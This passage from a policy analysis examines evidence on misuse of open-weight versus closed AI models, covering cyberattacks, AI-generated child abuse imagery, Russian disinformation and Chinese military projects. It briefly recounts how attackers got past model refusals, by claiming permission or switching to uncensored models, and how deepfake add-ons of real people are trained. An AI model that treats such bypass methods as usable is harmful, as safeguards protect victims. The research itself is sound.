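Providers also miss some misuse of their own models. Google found hacking groups using relays that combine many accounts, which can hide each user's pattern of requests, and experimenting with scripts that register premium accounts and immediately cancel them. Other attackers steal access, and the provider's logs then list the victim as the customer. Mandiant investigated several break-ins in 2026 in which attackers ran up AI charges on a victim's account, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent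 writing and launching exploits* (2026). Underground shops resell this access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. Counting accounts can therefore understate the number of criminals when several share a stolen key, or overstate it when one uses many accounts.

Attackers also combine models. According to Transmit Security, OpenAI has observed that threat activity is rarely confined to one platform or model. An operation that used ChatGPT for emails and a private model for malware could therefore appear in OpenAI's report as a ChatGPT case, even though the more dangerous step depended on the private model.

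The reports are selections of notable cases, and few give totals that a researcher could use in an interrupted time series. Their "first observed" dates are also a poor guide to whether a practice started before or after a particular release, because a first sighting gives only the latest date by which the practice had begun. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that in September Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Ten weeks later Google described a system called exploit_agent, which compared web applications before and after a security fix, looked for the flaw, and wrote and launched an exploit without human involvement. The evidence for it came from a server that its operator had left exposed. Google still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be three to six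 months away, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Because exploit_agent was connected to several frontier and local models, it also can't be clearly classed as misuse of either closed or open-weight models.

### Forum monitoring

Security firms collect posts from criminal forums and chat channels, so a case enters their data only when someone writes about a model. Open models are more visible in these posts than in company logs, because people who run a model at home ask for help setting it up. But the number of posts may not reflect the amount of misuse, since someone who asks about graphics cards may never buy one, and a gang with a working system has little reason to post.

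Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed account of self-hosting. Forum users of every skill level were exploring self-hosted models to avoid moderation, bans and loss of privacy. Some had installed uncensored variants, including versions of WizardLM and OpenHermes, and asked them for ransomware, phishing kits and other malicious code. But Check Point judged self-hosting "still limited in practice". Users estimated that a good private system would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train, and admitted that these models often made things up. A seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive".

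Check Point found support for this view in tests by the developers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security tool that criminals had discussed. In those tests, commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, for about $0.03 per vulnerability, while code from locally hosted models was "often broken". These results predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they don't show how criminals would rate the open models of mid-2026. Check Point also warns that its forum evidence comes mostly from unsophisticated users, because more capable ones leave far fewer traces.

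Two other firms reported a shift to open models later in the year. KELA's *2026 AI Threat Landscape Report* (2026) describes attackers moving from closed frontier models to self-hosted DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. KELA draws on dark-web monitoring and on data taken by infostealers, malware that copies passwords and other files from infected computers. Its published highlights don't quantify the move, but they report more than 49,700 active session cookies for AI platforms on dark-web markets, which let a buyer enter someone else's account. That figure suggests that the trade in hosted access continues, although it can't show how many criminals have stopped using hosted models.

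Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers January to June 2026. Flashpoint ran language-analysis software on the forum and chat messages it had collected and counted more than 22 million illicit posts that discussed or advertised AI for crime, or about 120,000 a day. Flashpoint mentions heavy spamming and sales activity on these channels, so the total probably includes many repeated advertisements. It also does not measure how many people ran a model themselves.

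Flashpoint's main claim is that criminals now run models privately and have less need to discuss them in public. This is also difficult to test with Flashpoint's own data, because a loss of interest would reduce posts too. Both Flashpoint and KELA sell the monitoring they recommend against this threat. Check Point also sells security products, but it shows the posts behind its conclusion and reports evidence that local models disappointed their users. Check Point's finding is better supported for early 2026. A later shift is plausible but has not been measured.

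Advertisements for underground AI services can make self-hosting look more common than it is. Google's February 2026 report found that some of these services claimed to run independent models but relied on commercial platforms, according to iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. A researcher who believed the advertisements would count misuse of closed models as misuse of self-hosted ones.

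Counts of model names have different weaknesses. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) found that forum users mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model in 2025 (6.5 times as often). Cyber Daily's *CrowdStrike says cyber criminals are rapidly adopting AI for cyber crime* (2026) lists Gemini second, followed by Grok, DeepSeek and Claude. Qwen and Llama were also among the ten most mentioned models.

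The forums in CrowdStrike's count had both criminal and non-criminal users, and some people wrote "ChatGPT" to mean any language model. Mentions rose mainly after new versions, complaints about performance, and service outages. CrowdStrike's web page for the report leaves out these qualifications and attributes the 550% figure to "criminal forums". The report also calls DeepSeek a self-hosted model, although many people use it through the company's app. The figures are decent evidence of which products forum users talk about, but they don't measure how much crime involved each model.

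CrowdStrike's other prominent figure is an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. As worded, this counts all attacks by groups that use AI, which may include attacks where they didn't use it. The number could also rise because analysts recognised AI use in more groups. It does not separate open models from closed ones.

### Files that attackers leave behind

Recovered files show what people did with a model, which forum posts rarely can. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), from the security group Cisco Talos, analysed logs of users' prompts that applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had stored on attackers' computers. The logs showed people writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations and searching for flaws. Skilled users built sophisticated tools, while novices produced working but limited ones.

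Most users got past a model's refusals without an elaborate trick, often just by claiming to have permission. Open weights would have added little for them because closed models were good enough. One user abandoned a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Uncensored models are usually altered open-weight models. If this one was, the case is direct evidence that someone turned to open weights because of a safeguard.

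The sample is probably biased toward attackers who made mistakes and toward cloud models, because the researchers drew it from applications that people mainly use with those models. Users already banned by a provider would also leave fewer logs, which could make safeguards look weaker than they are. This may partly explain the contrast with Check Point's forum users, who complained that easy public jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) had become scarce and that providers eventually closed their accounts.

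Exposed files can also reveal private models. According to Breached.Company, researchers found an attack run with DeepSeek because the software agent had accidentally published its operator's files. Check Point learned that one developer had built the VoidLink malware with a commercial AI tool, but only because the developer had left development files exposed. Both discoveries depended on carelessness, and a careful attacker could have used the same model without appearing in the record.

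### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely largely on news coverage, so they are more likely to include unusual or famous cases than routine fraud.

An entry helps measure the effect of open releases only if it identifies the model and how the attacker ran it. Journalists often depend on victims, police or security firms for this information, and the Google and Sysdig cases show that even specialists may not have it. Missing names can make the share of misuse involving open models very uncertain. For example, if 24 of 100 entries name a closed model, 6 name an open one and 70 name none, open models make up 20% of the identified cases, but their share of all 100 could be anywhere from 6% to 76%.

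The 70 unnamed cases may include a larger share of open models than the other 30. A provider can identify its own model from its logs and publish the case, but nobody has equivalent logs for every private copy of an open model.

### How unequal detection can reverse a comparison

Suppose attackers cause 600 incidents a year with open models and 400 with closed ones, and investigators identify 3% of the open-model incidents and 30% of the closed-model incidents. The public record would then contain 18 open-model cases and 120 closed-model cases. Closed models would account for 87% of recorded misuse, although open models caused 60% of the incidents.

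Now suppose a new open release doubles the incidents with open models to 1,200, while some criminals leave closed services and incidents there fall to 300. Detection rates stay the same:

| Model used | Actual, before | Recorded, before | Actual, after | Recorded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 400 | 120 | 300 | 90 |
| Open | 600 | 18 | 1,200 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 138 | 1,500 | 126 |

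In an invented example, actual incidents rise by 50% after the release, but recorded incidents fall by about 9%. A researcher who looked only at the recorded total would conclude that misuse had declined. No source gives the true detection rates.

At the start of the example, open models are involved in 1.5 times as many incidents as closed ones. Closed models will look more misused if investigators are more than 1.5 times as likely to identify an incident involving a closed model as one involving an open model, so the reversal does not require a tenfold difference in detection.

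A researcher who knew the detection rates could correct the counts by dividing each one by its rate. For open models, 18 / 0.03 gives the original 600 incidents. But if the rate for open models could be anywhere between 1% and 6%, the same 18 cases could represent between 300 and 1,800 incidents, a range that runs from below the 400 incidents with closed models to far above it.

Changes within one category are easier to interpret. In the example, recorded open-model cases double from 18 to 36, matching the actual doubling because the detection rate stays constant. But if attention around a famous release raised that rate from 3% to 6%, recorded cases would also double even if misuse had not increased.

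## Open image models and sexual abuse imagery since 2022

In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, about four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a closed model. People soon used open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The evidence includes offenders' own discussions and thousands of altered models on public websites, so it doesn't depend on a rise in any statistic. That makes image models a good positive control, a case where researchers know an effect exists and can check whether their methods detect it. If abuse statistics had not shown this harm, the lack of a rise in statistics on other harms would be very weak evidence that those harms had not increased.

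### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, began monitoring AI imagery in early 2023. It therefore has no count from before Stable Diffusion's release, which rules out an interrupted time series. There was presumably almost no photorealistic AI imagery before then, although people could already fake photographs with ordinary editing software.

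By June 2023 the IWF had confirmed AI abuse imagery at seven addresses on the open web. In a month-long study of a single dark-web forum that September, its analysts examined 11,108 AI images and found that 2,978 broke UK law, according to the IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023). Of those, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. The much larger numbers in September are probably due more to where the analysts looked than to three months of growth.

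The IWF's regular figures come from reports. Each report usually covers one web page, which may contain many images. The IWF's pages *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* give the counts up to 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the latest count, which covers only still images.

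| Period | Reports with realistic AI imagery | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | – | – |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The number of still images for 2024 comes from subtraction. The IWF assessed 15,036 images and videos over 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 were from 2025.

The trend depends heavily on what is counted. In 2025, reports rose by 154% and the combined number of images and videos rose by about 14%, but the number of still images fell by roughly a third. The IWF's analysts believe that offenders may have moved from still images to video, although the IWF doesn't record this. The 40% increase in the 2026 headline comes from comparing six months with an unusually low year. The monthly rate of still images was about 80% higher than in 2024.

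The IWF also cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports. The dark-web study covered one part of the internet, whereas 73 of the 74 reports from April to September 2024 concerned the ordinary web, according to the IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases*. The counts therefore show that there is a lot of this material and that it has become more common where the IWF looks, but they can't give a reliable growth rate for the whole internet.

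Video provides a second test, this time with a baseline. Several developers released open video models in 2025, and the IWF's analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. The Japan Times reported 1,286 AI abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same months of 2024. The full-year total was more than 260 times that of 2024. Reports rose only about two and a half times, so extra searching is unlikely to explain most of the increase. But closed video generators also improved that year, and the IWF says only that open models may have contributed.

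All these increases were visible only because IWF analysts labelled AI material separately within the overall total. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of every kind in 2025, up from 291,730 the year before, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). Reports with realistic AI imagery grew by 298, or about 1.5% of that increase.

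Those labels may become less reliable. Analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 the IWF found that styles had become too varied for this to work. If more AI images pass as photographs, the recorded count could level off while the real number keeps growing.

### How investigators connected the images to open models

An image seldom reveals which model made it, so the evidence of a link to open weights comes mainly from what offenders wrote. Milmo (2023), in *CSO exposes that paedophiles use open-source AI to create child sexual abuse*, reported an IWF warning that offenders were using freely available AI software and discussing it on their forums. A month later, the IWF reported that offenders had trained custom models on images of known victims and were sharing manuals for such fine-tuning. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026),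 it quoted forum users who praised newer tools for being uncensored and open to further training.

This is better evidence of openness than most forum monitoring provides, because the analysts saw both the discussions and the resulting images. It doesn't show what share of the images came from open models, and no published count gives that share.

### Downloadable models of real people

The altered models are easier to count. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute studied models built to depict identifiable people. They collected records from Civitai, a website where users share image models, and selected every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". They found that this tag almost always meant photorealistic images of a real person.

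The study found 34,439 such models, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models came from 2,804 users, about half of whom had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975.

About 80% of the models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights unchanged. This needs far less memory than retraining the whole model. A hobbyist may need only a few dozen photographs and a consumer-grade computer.

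The researchers also searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing models, for variants of two open model families. They left out rarely used variants and labelled the rest by hand:

| Model family | Variants examined | Variants depicting real people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) |

The study comes closest to a before-and-after test with Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Civitai opened in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion came out, so its records can't show what changed with that release, but they cover the 21 months before Flux. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024 and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. The total would not have jumped if users had only switched from Stable Diffusion to Flux. However, Hawkins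 and colleagues did not fit a statistical model or use a comparison group, so the site's growth could account for part of the increase.

The study measures the supply of tools, not the number of abusive images. Someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. Not every picture of a celebrity is sexual, either. Creators tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so creators have a reason to omit such tags. The count also excludes privately shared models.

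Websites can still restrict the distribution of models after their release. The researchers found no models on Civitai designed for photorealistic images of children, and the company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material. Thousands of models for generating images of adult women, which the site's rules did not clearly forbid, remained available.

### The American figures and training-data scans

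The most dramatic figures come from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of suspected exploitation through its CyberTipline. In *Generative AI (GAI)*, NCMEC counts 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI abuse rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025.

Most of the 2025 reports did not come from discovering an offender. Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of them after scanning data it had gathered to train its models. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that these were included in the AI total because the reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies tick it whether a user made an abusive image with AI, a user asked for one, or the company found an old photograph in its training data.

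In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Amazon's software had compared AI training files with a database of known abuse images, and the company told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Some of the files may not have shown abuse, because Amazon had set the software to accept loose matches, which produced many false positives. For about six months, newspapers and politicians cited the total as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images.

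NCMEC has since broken the 2025 reports down, with every figure a minimum except Amazon's:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training-data scans | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
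| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but its role unclear | 133,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports, about 12% of the headline figure, across the three categories of user activity: possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI abuse material. Nobody has sorted the 67,000 reports from 2024 in the same way, so comparing the two totals doesn't show that offending almost tripled. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If it marked all of them as involving AI, it also accounted for 46% of that year's AI total.

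NCMEC's own examination of files is a better measure of the material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Companies marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated in that period, even though the form had let them do so since October 2023. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse material.

These data are weak evidence about open models. American companies must report exploitation they become aware of on their own services, so images made at home with Stable Diffusion reach NCMEC only if someone uploads them to a service that detects them. Reports of attempts to generate images are therefore likely to come mostly from hosted services. OpenAI, which runs closed models, filed about 75,000 of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025.

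### Did offenders need downloadable weights?

Custom models of particular victims almost certainly depended on open weights. No mainstream provider would knowingly train a model on abuse images for a customer, and LoRA requires access to the model's weights. In 2025 the IWF found subscription sites that let customers generate images from a choice of models of children, some of them based on known victims. Customers used these models without downloading them, but whoever built the models probably started from open weights.

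Closed services can be enough for cruder manipulation, without any need for downloadable weights. In January 2026 X announced limits on its chatbot Grok after reports that users could instruct it to sexualise pictures of women and children. The British regulator Ofcom investigated. If open image models had never existed, some offenders would have used a service like Grok, and others would have used editing software.

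X said it would stop Grok from editing images of people in revealing clothes, and that it would block similar images of real people in countries where they are illegal. Whether or not these limits worked, Stability AI could not have imposed them on downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion.

Some records don't show which of these routes was used. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that these images could have been made with AI, "nudify" apps or ordinary editing. A nudify app may run an open model, but neither the child nor the service would normally know.

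The evidence that openness had an effect is therefore strongest for the early material. Closed image services generally filtered sexual content, offenders discussed open models, and the custom models they made required access to weights. By 2026, Grok and many nudify apps were available, so a rise in the total is weaker evidence of an effect of openness. The early evidence supports Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open image models carried considerable marginal risk, but it doesn't quantify that risk.

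This case is also a discouraging example for the time-window argument. Stable Diffusion was released about four months after DALL-E 2 was announced, and the defences took far longer. Britain has since made it a crime to adapt a model to produce child abuse material or to distribute such a model, with up to five years in prison for developing one that makes hyper-realistic images. In March 2026, more than three and a half years after Stable Diffusion's release, the IWF was still asking the government to require companies to test their models for this risk before release.

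### Why this harm became visible

Four conditions helped investigators see the harm from open image models. They apply much less well to cyberattacks, and hardly at all to weapons capable of mass casualties:

| Condition | Abuse imagery | Cyberattacks | Mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offence is common | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model's output is itself evidence | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
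| Dedicated bodies collect and label cases | Yes | Partly | No public equivalent |
| Capable weights run on a home computer | Yes | Weaker models only | Possibly, but other obstacles remain |

Small changes are easier to detect when an offence is common. Realistic AI imagery appeared in fewer than 0.2% of the IWF's confirmed reports in 2025, but that still came to 491 reports. Cybercrime is also common enough for a small change to be detectable. If an attack with a biological weapon occurs once in several decades, a model could double the risk and many years could still pass without an attack.

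An abusive image is both the offence and the evidence of it, and an analyst who finds one may be able to tell that a machine made it. Malicious code can contain similar traces, as did the exploit Google examined, but a competent attacker can remove them. A stolen database or an encrypted server reveals even less about the tools used in the attack. With weapons, a model's answers are only one step towards the harm. Investigators would notice an attack, but they might learn nothing about the model unless they recovered the attacker's computer. They might never hear of an abandoned plan.

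Organisations such as the IWF and NCMEC employ people to find abuse material, compare it with known files and label what is AI-made. Cybersecurity has many more investigators, but they work for competing firms that each hold part of the evidence, and victims often have reasons to keep a breach quiet. Police and intelligence agencies would investigate a suspected weapons plot intensively, but they would have good reason to keep the details secret, so outsiders could not track the number of such cases over time.

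Being able to run open image models at home let many people adopt them quickly, which increased the harm, but it also kept image generation out of any provider's logs. The harm became visible because offenders shared what they made. Hackers can run small open models at home too, but the strongest ones need rented servers or expensive hardware, which slows adoption and may leave payment records. An attacker building a weapon would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which are harder to obtain than a home computer.

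## Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

On 23 July 2024, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. On Epoch AI's index, it was level with the best closed model for about seven weeks. If publishing a frontier model were enough to cause a wave of harm, one should have followed this release. Most of those who assessed the danger in 2024 didn't expect one. The best-documented misuse of Llama models since then involved smaller and older versions.

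### The model and its hardware

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took almost 50 times as much computing as training the largest Llama 2 model. Meta released it with new versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), all under a community licence. Meta also published Llama Guard 3, an optional classifier that cut rule-breaking answers by 65% on average in its tests.

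Few people could run the 405B model on their own hardware. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so Meta spread the model over 16 chips in two machines. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 405 gigabytes, which still requires at least six H100s. The 8B model needs 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and about 4 at half a byte, which is small enough for an ordinary gaming computer.

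Meta's own scores, in per cent, show where the models stood that month:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.0 | 69.8 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.8 | 30.8 | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 72.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
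| Mathematics (MATH) | 51.9 | 43.1 | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |

The 405B model beat GPT-4 on all four tests and came close to GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well ahead of it on science. The 8B model was roughly as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed model.

### Meta's risk tests

Meta asked 62 of its staff, half of them experienced in offensive security, to attempt a simulated attack with only the internet for help, then a second attack of similar difficulty with the 405B as well. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. This result is slightly more reassuring because practice should have helped them on the second attempt. But with 31 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement only if it was at least half a standard deviation (2.8/√31 ≈ 0.50), so Meta could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

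The team also had the models attempt a ransomware attack autonomously. The models found open ports and network services efficiently but never broke into the target machine, in 20 runs with the 70B and 23 with the 405B. The 405B's result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%, which would matter to an attacker who can keep trying. In a phishing test, the 70B deceived its simulated victim in 24% of attempts and the 405B in 14%. Another copy of the 70B played the victim and a third judged the results, so these percentages may be a poor guide to how real people would respond.

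To test whether Llama 3 would help people plan chemical or biological attacks, Meta gave teams of two people six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 models with search tools, a library of scientific papers and software for running code. Experts scored the plans on accuracy, detail and chances of success, and the teams with Llama did not score significantly higher. Meta concluded there was a low risk that the release would make such attacks more likely. The exercise tested only planning, so it can't show whether the model would help someone solve problems in the laboratory. Meta also had an interest in finding a low risk, since it wanted to release the model.

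### What others expected

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published its own assessment of open-weight models the same month, after collecting 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

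Its plan was to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, thresholds and possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as whether an AI agent can manipulate its surroundings. Others would be social, such as how widely people have adopted a system or how easily they can buy materials for a weapon.

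NTIA worked through one example, the risk that models let more people build a weapon. It used two indicators with four levels each:

| Level | Expertise needed to build the weapon with the model's help | Source of materials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctorate | Specialist supplier, heavy regulation |
| 2 | Master's degree | Specialist supplier, light regulation |
| 3 | Bachelor's degree or serious hobby | Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions |
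| 4 | None beyond an average adult's | Local shop or internet search |

As either indicator moved down the table, the responsible agency would consider stronger measures, which might apply to the materials rather than the model. This design is especially useful for rare disasters because the indicators can change before any attack.

The plan also relied on the lag between closed and open-weight models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Officials would test the best closed models to see early what open ones would soon be able to do, and any restriction would have to come before an open model had the capability. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks, and warned that without better monitoring, officials might get the evidence for a restriction only after somebody had released the dangerous model.

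The government's CAISI has since done some of the technical work NTIA wanted by comparing the capabilities of GLM-5.2 with those of closed American models. That comparison covers only part of NTIA's plan, which also called for social indicators and for thresholds that would trigger a response.

Karnofsky (2024) made a more definite forecast that September in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He wrote that even the most powerful models of the day were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks from cyberattacks or from chemical and biological weapons. Later in the paper, he said more cautiously that they "likely" lacked the ability to greatly increase the number of people who could deploy such weapons.

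Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of an if-then commitment, in which a developer or regulator agrees in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. In his main example, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then keep the model's weights safe from terrorists and offer the model only in ways that reliably stop users from getting this advice. An open release would break both conditions. Below that level of capability, the commitment requires little beyond testing. Karnofsky's approach therefore allowed the release of Llama 3.1, and he would not have expected a catastrophe to follow.

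### CopyCop's switch to Llama

The clearest case of criminal or hostile use of Llama 3 involves CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs it with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The security firm Recorded Future concluded in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network was very likely using uncensored Llama 3 models on its own servers to write articles, as the Washington Post had reported in October 2024.

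Much of the evidence came from the operators' carelessness. One article still contained the model's reply to its instructions, including a statement that its knowledge cutoff was January 2023. Dougan told a Moscow audience that he was using an uncensored Llama, and he showed a script on French television that used Ollama, a program for running models locally.

The analysts were less sure which Llama model CopyCop used. They named two uncensored variants of the 8B as likely candidates, partly because these were the most popular ones available. Their report calls the underlying model Llama 3.1 in one passage, but the variants' names suggest it was the original Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024. The training dates also fit Llama 3 better, since Recorded Future says the base model's knowledge ends in March 2023, whereas Meta says the training data for Llama 3.1 ran to the end of that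 year. CopyCop therefore probably used a model about a fiftieth the size of the 405B and released three months earlier.

This misuse depended on open weights because it relied on uncensored variants. Dougan had complained about the Western bias of existing models and asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to retrain them on. It is much less clear that the switch did additional harm. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* cites an earlier finding that CopyCop was publishing more than 19,000 articles a month by May 2024, when Llama 3 was only weeks old. CopyCop also registered 120 new sites in three days that month, according to Recorded Future, although its AI-written material was getting little or no attention on social media.

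In 2025 the network added at least 300 sites in under nine months and expanded into Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Language models help with translation, so Llama may have contributed to this. But many of the sites did little. Of 35 aimed at Americans, 29 only republished rewritten news. Most of the material that attracted readers was deepfakes and fabricated investigations, which people had prepared individually and pro-Russian influencers then promoted. Recorded Future said the network's methods were broadly unchanged and thought the uncensored models were probably a handicap, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions.

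The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers, so lack of money may not explain why CopyCop used such a small model. Rewriting a news story doesn't require a frontier model. The market for uncensored models also supplies mostly small ones. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that more than half of the uncensored models it identified came in a format meant for consumer hardware.

A monitoring programme could easily have overlooked this case. NTIA's report covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the definition in a 2023 presidential order. The agency noted that Llama 3 8B fell outside this definition even though it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. Incident databases have the opposite problem. The summary of OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) attributes the campaign to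 "Llama 3 AI models", a label that also fits the 405B, so a researcher who counted incidents by model family could mistake this one for misuse of a frontier model.

### Military research in China

ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool that Reuters reported on in 2024, was built on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, and its developers published their work before Meta released the 405B. They came from three institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, and built the tool to gather and process intelligence. The Japan Times (2024), which carried the Reuters story, and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) both identify the model as Llama 2 13B. Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) also links it to Llama 2 but describes a model from February 2023 trained on one trillion tokens. That sounds more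 like the first LLaMA, because Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion.

ChatBIT's abilities are also easy to overstate. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* put it at around 90% of GPT-4's performance in its headline, but Cheung attributes that figure to Vicuna-13B, an earlier model built on LLaMA. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a model's wording with a reference text. Those scores don't show that ChatBIT helps an army fight.

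Cheung found two other military projects, both in simulation. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises. A team at the aircraft manufacturer AVIC used a Llama 2 model to choose settings for jamming enemy radar and reported that scores for its jamming strategy improved by 25–31%. Chinese military experts also want small models for frontline equipment with little computing power, so they would have reason to prefer small models even if large ones were easy to run.

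| User | Model | Parameters | Sign that the 405B was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Uncensored Llama 3 (likely) | 8 billion | None |
| Academy of Military Science | LLaMA or Llama 2 | 13 billion | None |
| NORINCO | Llama 2 | 70 billion | None |
| AVIC | Llama 2 | Not stated | None |

All three Chinese projects broke the ban on military use in Meta's licence, but Meta accepted some military uses. According to Fortune (2024), it was promoting Llama for American national security days after the Reuters report.

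### What the release can test

July 2024 is the wrong starting date for studying any of these cases, because the models involved were already available. An interrupted time series around the release of the 405B would include those models' effects in the baseline level of misuse.

The cases also don't rule out misuse of the 405B. Cheung was writing in November 2024, about three months after its release, which was too soon for much military research on it to have been published. CopyCop was exposed partly by errors that a stronger model would have made less often, so misuse of small models may be easier to detect. The 405B could also have contributed to misuse indirectly, because Meta used it to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models during training. Anyone who misused those models would have benefited from the 405B without running it.

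The absence of a catastrophic attack is very weak evidence about whether open models are dangerous. Suppose one person shares Karnofsky's view that open models will become dangerous once they are capable enough, and put the chance of no catastrophe following this release at 99%. Another believes that open models will never be dangerous and put it at 99.9%. When no catastrophe happens, the evidence favours the second view by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

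Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best model in the world, and no conspicuous wave of harm followed its release. This counts against the cruder fear that a model's rank alone makes it dangerous to publish. But the time-window argument concerns particular dangerous capabilities, and in Meta's tests the 405B couldn't break into a deliberately vulnerable machine. Society had almost no time to prepare for the model, but as far as anyone could measure, the model had little dangerous capability that called for preparation.

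## DeepSeek-R1 and its successors, from January 2025

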